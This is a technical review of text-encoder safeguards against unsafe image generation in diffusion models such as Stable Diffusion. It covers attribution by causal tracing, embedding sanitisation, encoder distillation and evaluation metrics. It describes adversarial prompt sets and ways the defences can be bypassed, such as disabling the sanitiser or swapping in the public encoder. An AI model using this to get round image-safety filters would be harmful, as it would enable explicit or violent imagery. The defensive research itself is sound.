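# Stopping unsafe image generation at the text encoder: attribution, embedding repair and encoder alignment in diffusion models

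## From prompt to image, and where a harmful request can be stopped

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Safety researchers have studied Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, more than any other. Its developers trained it on more than two billion captioned images from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) points out that the developers kept images that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate, so the model can produce nudity, gore and hateful imagery.

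One group of safeguards works on the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors before any image exists. Some of these methods perform attribution, which traces an unsafe image to particular tokens, layers, neurons or features. The others change the vectors that reach the image generator. Embedding sanitisation edits the vectors at run time without changing the encoder, while encoder alignment retrains the encoder to produce harmless vectors for unsafe prompts. Whether either can work depends on the details of how a prompt becomes an image.

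### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "A photo of dog". A tokeniser splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table then supplies a vector for each number. The sequence always has the same length, which is 77 positions in Stable Diffusion v1.4. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) describes its layout as a start token, the prompt, an end token and then padding. The dog prompt therefore has one start token, four words, one end token and 71 positions of padding. In v1.4, each padding position holds another copy of the end token.

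At this stage the vector for "dog" is the same in every prompt. The text encoder makes it depend on context. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. Its attention layers mix information between positions, but a causal mask limits each position to information from itself and the positions before it. The vector at "photo" therefore contains no information about the dog, while the vector at the end token draws on the whole prompt. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, uses that end vector to represent the text. Yu and colleagues add that the encoder has no mask over the padding, so the padding vectors also carry the prompt's meaning. The encoder's output, called the prompt embedding, is a matrix with 77 rows, one per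 position, and 768 numbers in each row.

A defence that cleans only the row under an offending word may leave the same meaning in the rows after it, and studies do not fully agree on how much each row matters. When Yu and colleagues blanked out single rows, the image kept its content unless the row was the start token's. Blanking the word rows changed the image a good deal, while blanking an equal number of padding rows hardly changed it. Kim and No found nearly the reverse on 458 prompts for which v1.4 reproduces a training image. With the word rows set to zero, the new images still scored 0.42 for similarity to the originals, where about 0.5 means little visible difference. With the end and padding rows set to zero, the score fell to 0.04. Memorised prompts may be a special case, but *STEDiff* (2026) also reports that a single end-token vector is enough to give a similar image. Padding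 seems to matter less in newer models. *Padding Tone* (2025) finds that Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and FLUX make little or no use of it.

The image side starts from noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the design behind Stable Diffusion, saved computation by working on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, instead of on pixels. The denoiser, in this case a U-Net, estimates the noise in the latent, the sampler subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats, typically about 50 times. The prompt embedding enters at each step through cross-attention:

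Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the latent image, the keys K and values V come from the prompt embedding, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. For each region of the image, the product QKᵀ measures how well that region matches each of the prompt embedding's 77 rows, and the softmax turns these matches into weights that sum to one. The region then receives the weighted sum of the value vectors, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as a linear combination of text vectors weighted by their correlation with the image features.

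Left at that, the pull of the prompt tends to be weak. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they dropped the condition (here, the text) at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time the denoiser makes both predictions and the sampler combines them:

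ε̃ = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

Here z is the noisy latent, c is the prompt embedding and s is the guidance scale. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, with s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans use w instead, where s = 1 + w. Scales run up to about 20, and they exaggerate harmful content in c just as they exaggerate the dog. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

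### Four places for a defence

A harmful request can be stopped at four points in the pipeline: the input, the encoder, the generator and the output. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) groups defences the same way. At the input, a text classifier can refuse the prompt outright, as the one in front of DALL·E 3 does. At the encoder, the Embedding Sanitizer from *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) subtracts harmful content from the prompt embedding. In the generator, Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third noise prediction, conditioned on a list of inappropriate subjects, and steers denoising away from it. At the output, Stable Diffusion's safety checker returns a black square if the image is too close to a list of sensitive concepts.

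The main argument for intervening at the text encoder is its position between the prompt and the rest of the model. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole model as G(τ(p)), where p is the prompt, τ is the text encoder and G is everything after it. If G stays frozen, the probability that an image shows a given concept depends only on the embedding τ(p). Two prompts with the same embedding therefore give the same distribution of images, even if their wording differs. So if an encoder maps an unsafe prompt to the embedding of a harmless one, G receives no information that distinguishes the two.

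A word filter has to list every term it blocks. In the embedding space, words of similar meaning tend to lie close together, so a method that learns to remove one has some chance of catching the others. Qiu and colleagues give "nude" and "naked" as an example. They also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. "Birthday suit" scores 0.61 against "nude", while "formal suit" scores 0.13, a distinction that a filter looking only for the word "suit" cannot make. Harmless phrases can also lie near harmful ones, which creates a risk of removing them too. Because the encoder is a separate part, a repair to it can be reused in generators that share it. Qiu and colleagues ran one module on Stable Diffusion v1.1 through v1.5 without changing the rest of the model.

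All of this assumes that the harm enters through the text. Qiu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a properly working model is very unlikely to generate nudity from a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a cute dog". That seems right for this example, but results from Schramowski and colleagues make the assumption less secure for other prompts. They collected 4,703 real user prompts, of which a standard toxicity classifier marked only 1.5% as toxic. Stable Diffusion v1.4 still generated inappropriate images 34% to 52% of the time, depending on the category.

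These numbers do not refute the assumption. The team found the prompts by searching a public gallery for images near keywords such as those for violence or self-harm, so the set over-represents prompts that produce unsafe images. A low toxicity score also shows only that the wording is inoffensive. The embedding may still carry an unsafe meaning, which an encoder-side method can then remove. Their test of the phrase "<country> body" for 50 countries is harder to reconcile with the assumption. With "japanese" in the blank, over 75% of the images were nude, against an average of 35%. The phrase doesn't mention nudity; the association comes from the training data, where 90% of the hundred images closest to "japanese body" were explicit. Stopping this at the encoder would require changing the embedding of an innocent adjective. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that safe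 prompts can yield unsafe images when biases in the data activate related directions in CLIP's space. The assumption probably holds for most deliberate requests for unsafe images but fails for some prompts that produce them by accident.

### Measuring harm and damage

The 4,703 prompts are now a standard test set called I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts". They cover hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A set this large produces too many images to check by hand, so nearly all published results depend on automatic detectors, two of which are very common.

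NudeNet marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Researchers differ widely on how high that score must be for a detection to count. Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at 0, Farashah and colleagues at 0.6 for most of their tests, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) at 0.8 to avoid too many false alarms. Researchers also differ on which body parts count. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) includes feet, armpits and bellies, while *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) includes only female breasts, genitals and the anus.

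The choice of which labels to count can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026), a study of a different type of image generator, breaks its I2P counts down by body part. Of the 1,042 detections for the unprotected model, 485 are armpits and 286 fall under the strict four-label list. UCE, a method that edits the cross-attention weights, lowers the full count by 38%, to 646, but raises the strict count from 286 to 326.

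Nudity detectors still make many errors when the threshold and list are fixed. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from its own defended model, while a stricter check for recognisable anatomy flagged none. However, the stricter check missed 4 of 19 true cases in validation. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) compared a nudity detector with manual review on images selected for clear cues, and found that the detector both missed nudity and raised false alarms.

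Q16 covers the other categories. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) built it on CLIP by tuning a pair of text vectors until they separated inappropriate from acceptable pictures in a human-rated collection. It tends to flag acceptable images too. Schramowski and colleagues put its false positive rate at roughly the rate that remained under their strongest setting, about 9%, so some of the 34% to 52% above is error. More recent work has begun to replace it. Alam and colleagues instead used LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that judges images, alongside NudeNet. The pair wrongly flagged 10% of safe images and missed 11% of unsafe ones, as judged by the majority vote of three people on 250 images.

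Two figures summarise the detectors' results. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts that still yield an image judged unsafe, so lower is safer. The erasure rate is the fraction by which a defence cuts the number of unsafe items detected, 1 − N′/N, where N is the count without the defence and N′ the count with it. Higher is safer, and the rate is negative if the defence increases the count. An image that goes from three exposed body parts to one improves by two thirds on the erasure rate but still counts as a successful attack under the ASR. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses "erasure rate" to mean the share of images from which the concept is absent, so its values are not comparable with those of Qiu and colleagues.

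A model that painted everything grey would do perfectly on both figures, so papers also report what happens to harmless prompts, usually captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the caption, normally multiplied by 100. It moves in a narrow band. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 31.31 in the tests of Qiu and colleagues, and nine safeguards on the same model range from 29.25 to 31.57, so a drop of two points is large. FID compares generated images with a reference set as two clouds of features:

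FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The μ terms are the average features of the reference and generated images, the Σ terms are their covariances, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. FID also depends heavily on the number of images. The same retrained encoder in *TEA* scores 13.96 on 5,000 captions and 46.50 on 1,000, so FID figures are comparable only within one table. Neither measure checks details such as whether the picture has the right number of dogs. A finer test, TIFA, scores images using questions of this kind.

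The hardest safety tests use adversarial prompts, which are optimised to produce unsafe images despite a defence. In black-box testing, the attacker can only submit prompts and look at the results. In white-box testing, the attacker also has the model's weights and can optimise prompts against them. Researchers often reuse three published prompt sets, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA, for black-box tests. On these sets, Farashah and colleagues measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of 92.58% for unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4 but only 42.79% for the newer v3.5-large, so an ASR means little without the figure for the same model undefended.

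White-box results are usually the better guide for a model that anyone can download, and black-box results for a closed service. Qiu and colleagues designed their sanitiser for closed services, and they acknowledge that someone with a copy of the model may be able to turn the sanitiser off.

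## Tracing image content to layers and tokens

A repair to the text encoder is easier to design if the unwanted content passes through a few identifiable places. To look for them, researchers change only one part of the network's internal state and see how the image changes. The best-known result of this kind comes from *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which concluded that in Stable Diffusion v1.4 the knowledge behind an object or a painter's style is spread across the denoiser but concentrated at a single point in the encoder. Later safety research has relied on this conclusion, although the experiments behind it included no unsafe prompts.

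### Causal tracing

Causal tracing began as a way to find where language models store facts, and Basu and colleagues adapted it to image generators. The method compares three runs of the model on one caption, such as "airplane in the style of van gogh".

In the clean run, the model generates the picture while the researchers record each layer's activation, the numbers that the layer outputs. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that the lookup table gives for "van gogh", before the encoder processes them, and the picture loses the painter's style. The restored run is the same as the corrupted one, except that the researchers replace one layer's activation with the copy from the clean run. If the style comes back, that activation holds enough information to restore it, and they call it a causal state. They repeat the test for each layer.

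The average indirect effect (AIE) measures how much a restored layer a changes the image for a caption c:

AIE(a) = | CLIPScore(x_restored(a), c) − CLIPScore(x_corrupted, c) |

Here x_restored(a) and x_corrupted are the images from the restored and corrupted runs, and the average is over captions. The corrupted image is the same whichever layer is tested, so the team compared only the CLIPScores of the restored images. To set a threshold, people looked at restored images for ten prompts per attribute and marked the layers that brought back the caption's content. The lowest average score among those layers became the threshold for the full set. The number of causal states therefore depends on this threshold, and a layer that scores just below it may still contribute.

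The full set had 168 captions about objects in places, 560 about artistic styles, 560 about colours and 56 about animals doing things. The team also wrote captions about viewpoint and number but excluded them because the model often got these wrong even in the clean run.

In the U-Net, which has 70 layers by the team's count, causal states were spread across many layers and differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for actions. Most cross-attention layers, where the text enters, were not causal for any attribute. The team also replaced the whole prompt embedding with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored one, and for some restored layers the right object still appeared. The restored activation came from a run with the original prompt,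 so the object still originated in the text, but once such an activation is in place, the denoiser can finish the object without further text input.

The results for the encoder were much simpler. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Of these 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer brought the content back, and only at the last token of the subject, such as "gogh" in "van gogh". This held for all four attributes. The location was the same in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

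A causal state is not necessarily where knowledge is stored, so the result for "gogh" is safer to read as a sign that the subject's information passes through the first layer early than as a sign that the encoder keeps its knowledge of Van Gogh there. Restoring the first layer at "gogh" repairs the information before most of the encoder has used it, so the later blocks can work normally. A repair halfway up may come too late, because other positions have already used the corrupted vectors. *SafeGuider* (2025) offers some support. In v1.4's encoder, the end token attends to every token of the prompt in every layer, fairly evenly in the first six and then more selectively to content words such as "umbrella". The order of processing can't be the whole explanation, though, since tracing in language models points to MLP layers in the middle of the network.

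### Diff-QuickFix

Basu and colleagues built an editing method, Diff-QuickFix, on their finding. It changes one matrix, W_out, in the encoder's first self-attention layer. This matrix converts the information gathered by attention into the layer's output. The user supplies pairs of captions, one with the concept to remove (such as "R2D2") and one with its replacement ("robot"). The replacement has the same role as an anchor prompt in later safety work, which is a harmless prompt whose embedding serves as the target for an unsafe one.

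For each pair i, the vector kᵢ is what reaches W_out at the last subject token of the original caption. The vector vᵢ is what the unedited matrix W′ produces for the replacement. Diff-QuickFix looks for the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

The first term makes the old caption produce the replacement's output. The second keeps the matrix close to its original values, which protects other prompts, and λ sets the balance. The expression is quadratic in W, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

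W = (λW′ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. No training is necessary. An edit takes less than a second, which the team puts at about 1,000 times faster than methods that fine-tune the U-Net.

The edits worked on Stable Diffusion v1.4, at least by CLIPScore (reported here without the usual multiplication by 100). For outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, similarity to the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. When the team removed 50 artists' styles at once, similarity to the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Removing one concept left the scores for other test concepts essentially unchanged. When the team made the same edit in any later self-attention layer, the model still drew the old concept, which they took as confirmation of the tracing result.

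The failures are more informative for safety. After an edit to remove Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced it, because the prompt shares no token with his name. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about Paris scenery still produced the tower. The edit acts on particular names, so related prompts can still lead the model to the same content. Basu and colleagues also warned that the U-Net keeps the concept, so an optimised prompt might bring it back, and that anyone with the weights could retrain the encoder to restore it. They left testing with adversarial prompts to later work.

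### Images from intermediate layers

If the encoder kept its knowledge in the first layer, the later layers would have little to add. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Diffusion Lens*. They stopped the encoder at an intermediate layer, applied its final normalisation step to the vectors for all positions, and gave the result to the denoiser in place of the finished prompt embedding. The resulting image shows what the denoiser can generate from the prompt as encoded up to that layer.

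They compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a 24-layer CLIP encoder, with DeepFloyd, which uses T5, a language model trained on text rather than on image-caption pairs. Human annotators, with help from the vision-language model GPT-4V, answered about 66,560 questions on whether particular objects, colours and relations were present.

In DeepFloyd, a single object typically appeared between layers 4 and 16, an object with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and two coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Early layers behaved like a "bag of concepts", with the right things present in the wrong relation. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers.

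The images developed less gradually across layers with CLIP than with T5. With T5, they showed first some animal, then some mammal, then the right species. With CLIP, the first recognisable image already looked much like the final animal, and later layers refined it. This fits the tracing result somewhat better than the T5 pattern does, although CLIP's later layers still change the image. Toker and colleagues conclude that knowledge retrieval is gradual, contrary to earlier accounts of facts stored in specific layers.

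The method can miss information that is present in an intermediate layer. The denoiser was trained on finished embeddings, so a poor image from layer 6 may mean that it can't use the vectors there, even if they contain the information. The finding about relations is still a problem for edits in the first layer, because some unsafe images depend on how ordinary people and objects relate to each other, and the encoder seems to encode such relations in later layers. Prompts for these images have no single name to edit.

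### Which token positions carry the content

An edit has to reach the right token positions as well as the right layer. In CLIP, the causal mask gives the start of the prompt an advantage. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) measured this advantage in Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 400 prompts that each named two animals, such as "a cat and a dog". Both animals appeared properly in only 12.25% of images. The first-named animal appeared alone in 46% and the second alone in 20%, and most of the remaining images showed a blend of the two. Swapping the names moved the advantage to the other animal, so it came from the order of the names.

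Their explanation is that information about the cat flows into the vector for "dog", but none flows back. When they replaced the later animal's vector with one from a prompt that named only that animal, the ratio of images showing only the first animal to images showing only the second fell from 2.30 to 1.45. The share of images with both animals also fell, from 12.25% to 7%, so the mixing evidently helps the model include both. Toker and colleagues saw a related pattern in CLIP, where the first noun of a caption tended to appear in an earlier layer whatever its grammatical role. In T5, the noun on which the other depended tended to appear first. Safety test results for v1.4 may therefore depend on where the unsafe word appears in the prompts.

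Chen and colleagues also masked parts of the finished prompt embedding, which helps resolve the disagreement between Yu and colleagues and Kim and No over which positions matter. With all the word positions masked, 96% of images still contained at least one of the animals or a blend, because the special tokens (start, end and padding) had kept the content. But with only the first animal and the words next to it masked, the second animal appeared alone in 82% of images and the first alone in just 3%. The image seems to depend mainly on the word vectors when they are present and on the special tokens when they are not, which fits the finding of Yu and colleagues that words matter more than padding. *TRCE* (2025), a concept erasure method, reports that setting the denoiser's attention to the end token to zero changes the image dramatically.

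Encoders differ in how they spread meaning across token positions. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) kept the vectors of chosen tokens, replaced the rest with vectors from an empty prompt, and looked at what the denoiser drew. In FLUX-schnell, a newer generator with T5 as its main encoder, one or two tokens usually carried the meaning of a whole expression. For example, the tokeniser splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. When they removed the tokens that produced nothing, about 98% of the images that had been correct stayed correct.

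In T5, the token that matters can be anywhere in the expression. In CLIP and Gemma, a language model that the generator SANA uses as its encoder, it is the last token, because information flows only forwards. CLIP also stores most of the meaning in one special token and little in the word vectors, whereas T5 and Gemma keep more of it in the words. A defence that scores each token for harm therefore can't assume that the obvious word, or the obvious part of it, is the one to change.

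*Padding Tone*, which used 500 prompts with ten images each, links the nearly empty padding in Stable Diffusion 2 to the text encoder being frozen during training, as it also was for SDXL, a larger successor. Padding carried meaning in models whose developers trained the encoder for image generation. In LLaMA-UNet, which uses an adapted language model as its encoder, images made from the padding alone were closer to the normal images than those made from the words alone. Retraining an encoder for safety might also move meaning into the padding as a side effect, but the study did not test this.

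FLUX is an intermediate case. Its encoder puts little information into the padding, but its denoiser updates the text vectors as it runs and adds visual information to the padding. Images generated with only the padding kept throughout denoising scored 0.72 for similarity to the normal images, against 0.46 for an empty prompt. Padding that is harmless when it leaves the encoder may therefore gain image content later, which a check on the encoder's output would miss.

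### Does tracing show where a safety edit belongs?

Farashah and colleagues state the usual inference that attributes sit in a few components of the text encoder but are spread widely over the U-Net, which has motivated methods that work on the text side. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) follows the tracing result closely and updates only the encoder's first block. The evidence for this inference is weaker than the number of methods built on it suggests.

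The tracing experiments leave a gap on unsafe content, because they corrupted the names of dogs, vases, colours and painters' styles, while nudity or violence can follow from a whole description. The closest evidence on unsafe content comes from *Concept Steerers* (2025), which changes the encoder's internal vectors while the model runs. For both nudity and violence, changes in later layers worked better than changes in early ones. On a set of violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell, layer 10 gave the lowest attack success rate, with layer 12 close behind. Steering vectors differs from editing weights, so this does not refute the tracing result, but it gives no reason to prefer the first layer for unsafe content.

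The result also depends on the encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on other models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers. The single causal state appeared again in Stable Diffusion v2.1 but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that it arises only when a generator uses one CLIP encoder by itself. Most newer generators use other encoder setups, and many use a diffusion transformer as the denoiser, which neither study traced.

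The same follow-up weakened the contrast with the U-Net. Its method, LocoGen, feeds an altered prompt to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers and the original prompt to all the others. If the altered prompt says "painting" where the original names Van Gogh, and the style disappears, those layers control the style. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, two neighbouring layers were enough for style and another two for objects and facts. In SDXL, three to five of the 70 layers were enough. Five evaluators looked at 132 pairs of images across the models and confirmed the change in 92.58% of judgements.

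This result can be reconciled with the 2023 finding that cross-attention layers mostly don't matter, because the two experiments test different things. Causal tracing tests whether restoring one layer can repair a corrupted run, while LocoGen tests whether giving a few layers different text can change an intact one. A concept can look scattered under causal tracing but concentrated under LocoGen, so tracing alone does not show that concepts are too diffuse in the U-Net to edit. DeepFloyd was difficult here too, because the controlling layers changed with the prompt. Edits based on the last subject token also failed, because T5 puts essential information in the tokens after it.

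Even if tracing reliably located content, that would not settle where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, by tracing 652 facts, editing each one at several layers and comparing the results. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. GPT-J does not make images, so these numbers don't carry over, but the move from tracing to encoder edits relies on the same assumption that failed in GPT-J, that tracing shows where to edit.

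*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) provides a direct counterexample for Stable Diffusion, because it edited the same v1.4 encoder in a single MLP layer well above the first block. Layer 9 worked best for one set of edits, such as making roses blue by default, and layer 7 for another, such as changing who holds a public office. The new content appeared in 98% and 93% of images for the edited prompts, with almost no change in FID. Edits to facial expressions worked better in lower layers, so the best layer depends on the content. ReFACT sometimes altered the whole face when it was meant to change only one feature.

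The difference from Diff-QuickFix is probably due to how each method chooses the new vector. Diff-QuickFix copies the vector that the replacement caption would produce at the edited layer. ReFACT searches for a vector that brings the encoder's final output at the end token close to the target, so it can compensate for information that other positions have already received. Later layers were therefore poor places for edits that copy a vector, but not necessarily for other edits. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* similarly separates the edit from its target, changing weights in the first block but setting the target at the last.

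A better argument for working at the encoder is that it sits between the prompt and the denoiser. This argument needs no tracing and holds for T5 as well as CLIP. Kaplan and colleagues tested FLUX-schnell on 110 prompts in which context gives a word the wrong meaning. For example, "bats fly around a baseball stadium" tends to produce baseball bats. Replacing the affected vectors with vectors from a shorter phrase encoded alone, such as "bats fly", cut the error rate from 94% to 14%, with the denoiser unchanged. The test involved ambiguous words and no unsafe content, but it shows that changing the encoder's output can redirect a recent generator without first locating where the encoder stores its knowledge.

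A text encoder repair has to cover every embedding that leads to the unwanted image, and there may be many. *Finding DoRI* (2025) studied training images that diffusion models have memorised and can reproduce. It found that embeddings that trigger the same image were widely scattered in the embedding space and could produce quite different activations inside the model. Methods that prune the weights thought to be responsible for an image also identified different weights. Memorised images are narrower targets than nudity or violence, so a repair for a whole category of harm probably has to cover an even larger region.

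## Scoring each token for harm and editing the prompt embedding

A method that edits the prompt embedding at run time must choose which of the 77 rows to change and what to replace them with. Changing too few leaves the unsafe meaning in neighbouring rows, while changing too many worsens the results for ordinary requests. In the Embedding Sanitizer, Qiu and colleagues train a small network to make both choices. The network gives every token a harm score, which they also present as an explanation of which words make a prompt unsafe.

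### How the Embedding Sanitizer works

The module sits between the text encoder and the denoiser and consists of two networks. E-Net, a Transformer with six attention layers, takes the whole prompt embedding and outputs one vector per token, which should contain the harmful part of that token's meaning. S-Net, a perceptron with two layers, converts each of these vectors into a score between 0 and 1. The module then subtracts the harmful part in proportion to its score:

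e′ᵢ = eᵢ − α · sᵢ · tᵢ

Here eᵢ is the encoder's vector for token i, tᵢ is the toxic component from E-Net, sᵢ is the score from S-Net, and α is a strength the operator can change at any time.

Suppose one of a vector's 768 numbers is 2.0 and the toxic component at that position is 0.6. With the default α of 3 and a score of 0.99, the new value is 2.0 − 3 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.22. With a score of 0.05, it is 1.91, so a token that the module rates as harmless keeps nearly all its meaning.

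The training formula has no α, which is equivalent to α = 1. In the example above, that would lower 2.0 only to about 1.41 at the higher score. The default setting therefore moves each vector three times as far as the training formula does. Qiu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 4.5 and found that higher ones generally erase more, with slightly worse CLIPScore and FID. They suggest a higher α for users who repeatedly break the rules. They also acknowledge that a single α applies to every kind of harm, so an operator can't be strict about nudity and lenient about violence.

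### Training on random words

Training requires neither images nor real unsafe prompts. For each of the seven I2P categories, the team chose one unsafe word and an opposite as its anchor: "nude" and "dressed", "violent" and "peaceful", "illegal" and "legal", and so on. A script builds an ungrammatical prompt by drawing random tokens from the encoder's vocabulary and inserting unsafe words at random positions. It then swaps each unsafe word for its opposite to make the matching anchor prompt. The team generated 320,000 pairs, and training took about an hour on one graphics card.

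The simplest loss would compare the sanitised unsafe prompt with the untouched anchor prompt. It has a flaw, because the random tokens sometimes include a synonym of an unsafe word, such as "topless". The script has no partner for "topless", so the word appears in both prompts, and the loss then trains the module to leave it alone. To avoid this, the team sanitised the anchor prompt as well:

L = ‖f(τ(p_u)) − f(τ(p_a))‖² + λ ‖f(τ(p_b)) − τ(p_b)‖²

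Here τ is the text encoder, f is the sanitiser, p_u and p_a are the unsafe prompt and its anchor, and p_b is a harmless caption from COCO. The vector for "topless" is close to the one for "nude", so a module that moves "nude" towards "dressed" tends to move "topless" the same way, which removes "topless" from the target. "Topless" scored 0.031 with the simple loss and 0.44 with the improved one. The improved loss raised the erasure rate from 57.3% to 85.2% on the MMA prompts and from 79.7% to 90.9% on SneakyPrompt, another published adversarial set. On Ring-A-Bell, the rate was about 99% with either loss.

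Because the module sanitises both prompts, it can also make the first term small by stripping most of the content from both. The second term counteracts this by penalising any change to harmless captions. Without it (λ = 0), erasure on MMA reached 96.1%, but CLIPScore fell to 27.07, a large drop on that scale. With λ = 0.1, CLIPScore recovered to 31.25, but erasure on MMA fell to 48.0%. The method is therefore very sensitive to λ, which the team set to 0.01.

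Training on random words also worked better than training on sentences. When the team trained the module on 50,000 sentences written by a language model instead, erasure fell from 99.1% to 64.2% on Ring-A-Bell and from 85.2% to 48.4% on MMA. They conclude that the training text does not have to be coherent. The comparison is not quite fair, because there were far fewer sentences than random prompts. Many adversarial prompts are not ordinary sentences, so random words may also resemble the test prompts more closely. The ablation has no results for I2P, which contains prompts written by real users.

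### Results on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and beyond

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the Embedding Sanitizer had an erasure rate of 74.8% across I2P, ranging from 66.5% for illegal activity to 90.2% for sexual content. The next best method, at 56.5%, was a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with a list of unwanted content. On the three adversarial sets, the sanitizer averaged 91.7%, against 75.7% for Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. SafeGen, which retrains the denoiser's self-attention layers, did better on MMA, at 94.5%. With the sanitizer, CLIPScore on harmless captions fell from 31.31 to 31.00, and FID improved slightly, from 25.15 to 24.56.

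These results are strong for prompts collected in advance, but they do not cover prompts that an attacker optimises against the sanitiser itself. The module can also run with other safeguards. Combined with ESD, which fine-tunes the denoiser, it erased at least 95% on every adversarial set, although CLIPScore fell to 28.85.

The Embedding Sanitizer did less well in an outside test. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a rival method of their own on all of I2P, with five images per prompt, and counted an image as harmful if NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. On v1.4, the Embedding Sanitizer cut the share of harmful images by about half, from 38.1% to 18.1%. This can be consistent with an erasure rate of 74.8%, because that rate counts detected items, not images. Safe Latent Diffusion did better at its strong setting, leaving only 11.8% of images harmful. Qiu and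 colleagues had found it well behind their own method, but they tested it at its medium setting.

The sanitiser had almost no effect on SDXL, where the share went from 33.6% to 33.5%. This is probably because SDXL has a second CLIP encoder. If the sanitiser cleans only the output of the encoder it was trained on, the other encoder still passes the unsafe meaning to the denoiser. The sanitiser's success on Stable Diffusion v1.1 through v1.5 is weaker evidence of portability than it appears, because those versions all use the same encoder.

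Because anyone with a copy of the model can switch the module off, Qiu and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output. They trained a copy of the text encoder to produce, directly from the prompt, the vectors that the original encoder and the sanitiser produce together:

L = ‖τ_ω(p) − f(τ(p))‖²

where τ_ω is the new encoder and p includes both unsafe and harmless prompts. The distilled encoder averaged 81.2% erasure on the adversarial sets, about ten points below the separate module, with a CLIPScore of 30.79 and an FID of 25.62. This turns embedding sanitisation into encoder alignment, and there is no longer a separate part to disable. It offers less protection against a determined user, who can replace the distilled encoder with the original CLIP encoder, which is public.

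### Do the token scores explain anything?

Only a few example phrases support using the scores as explanations. "Suit" scores 0.64 in "birthday suit" and 0.05 in "formal suit", so the score depends on context. "Naked" scores 0.90 although it was not among the training pairs, and "porn star" scores 0.30. But in "a nude person", the harmless word "person" scores 0.62, while "nude" scores 0.99.

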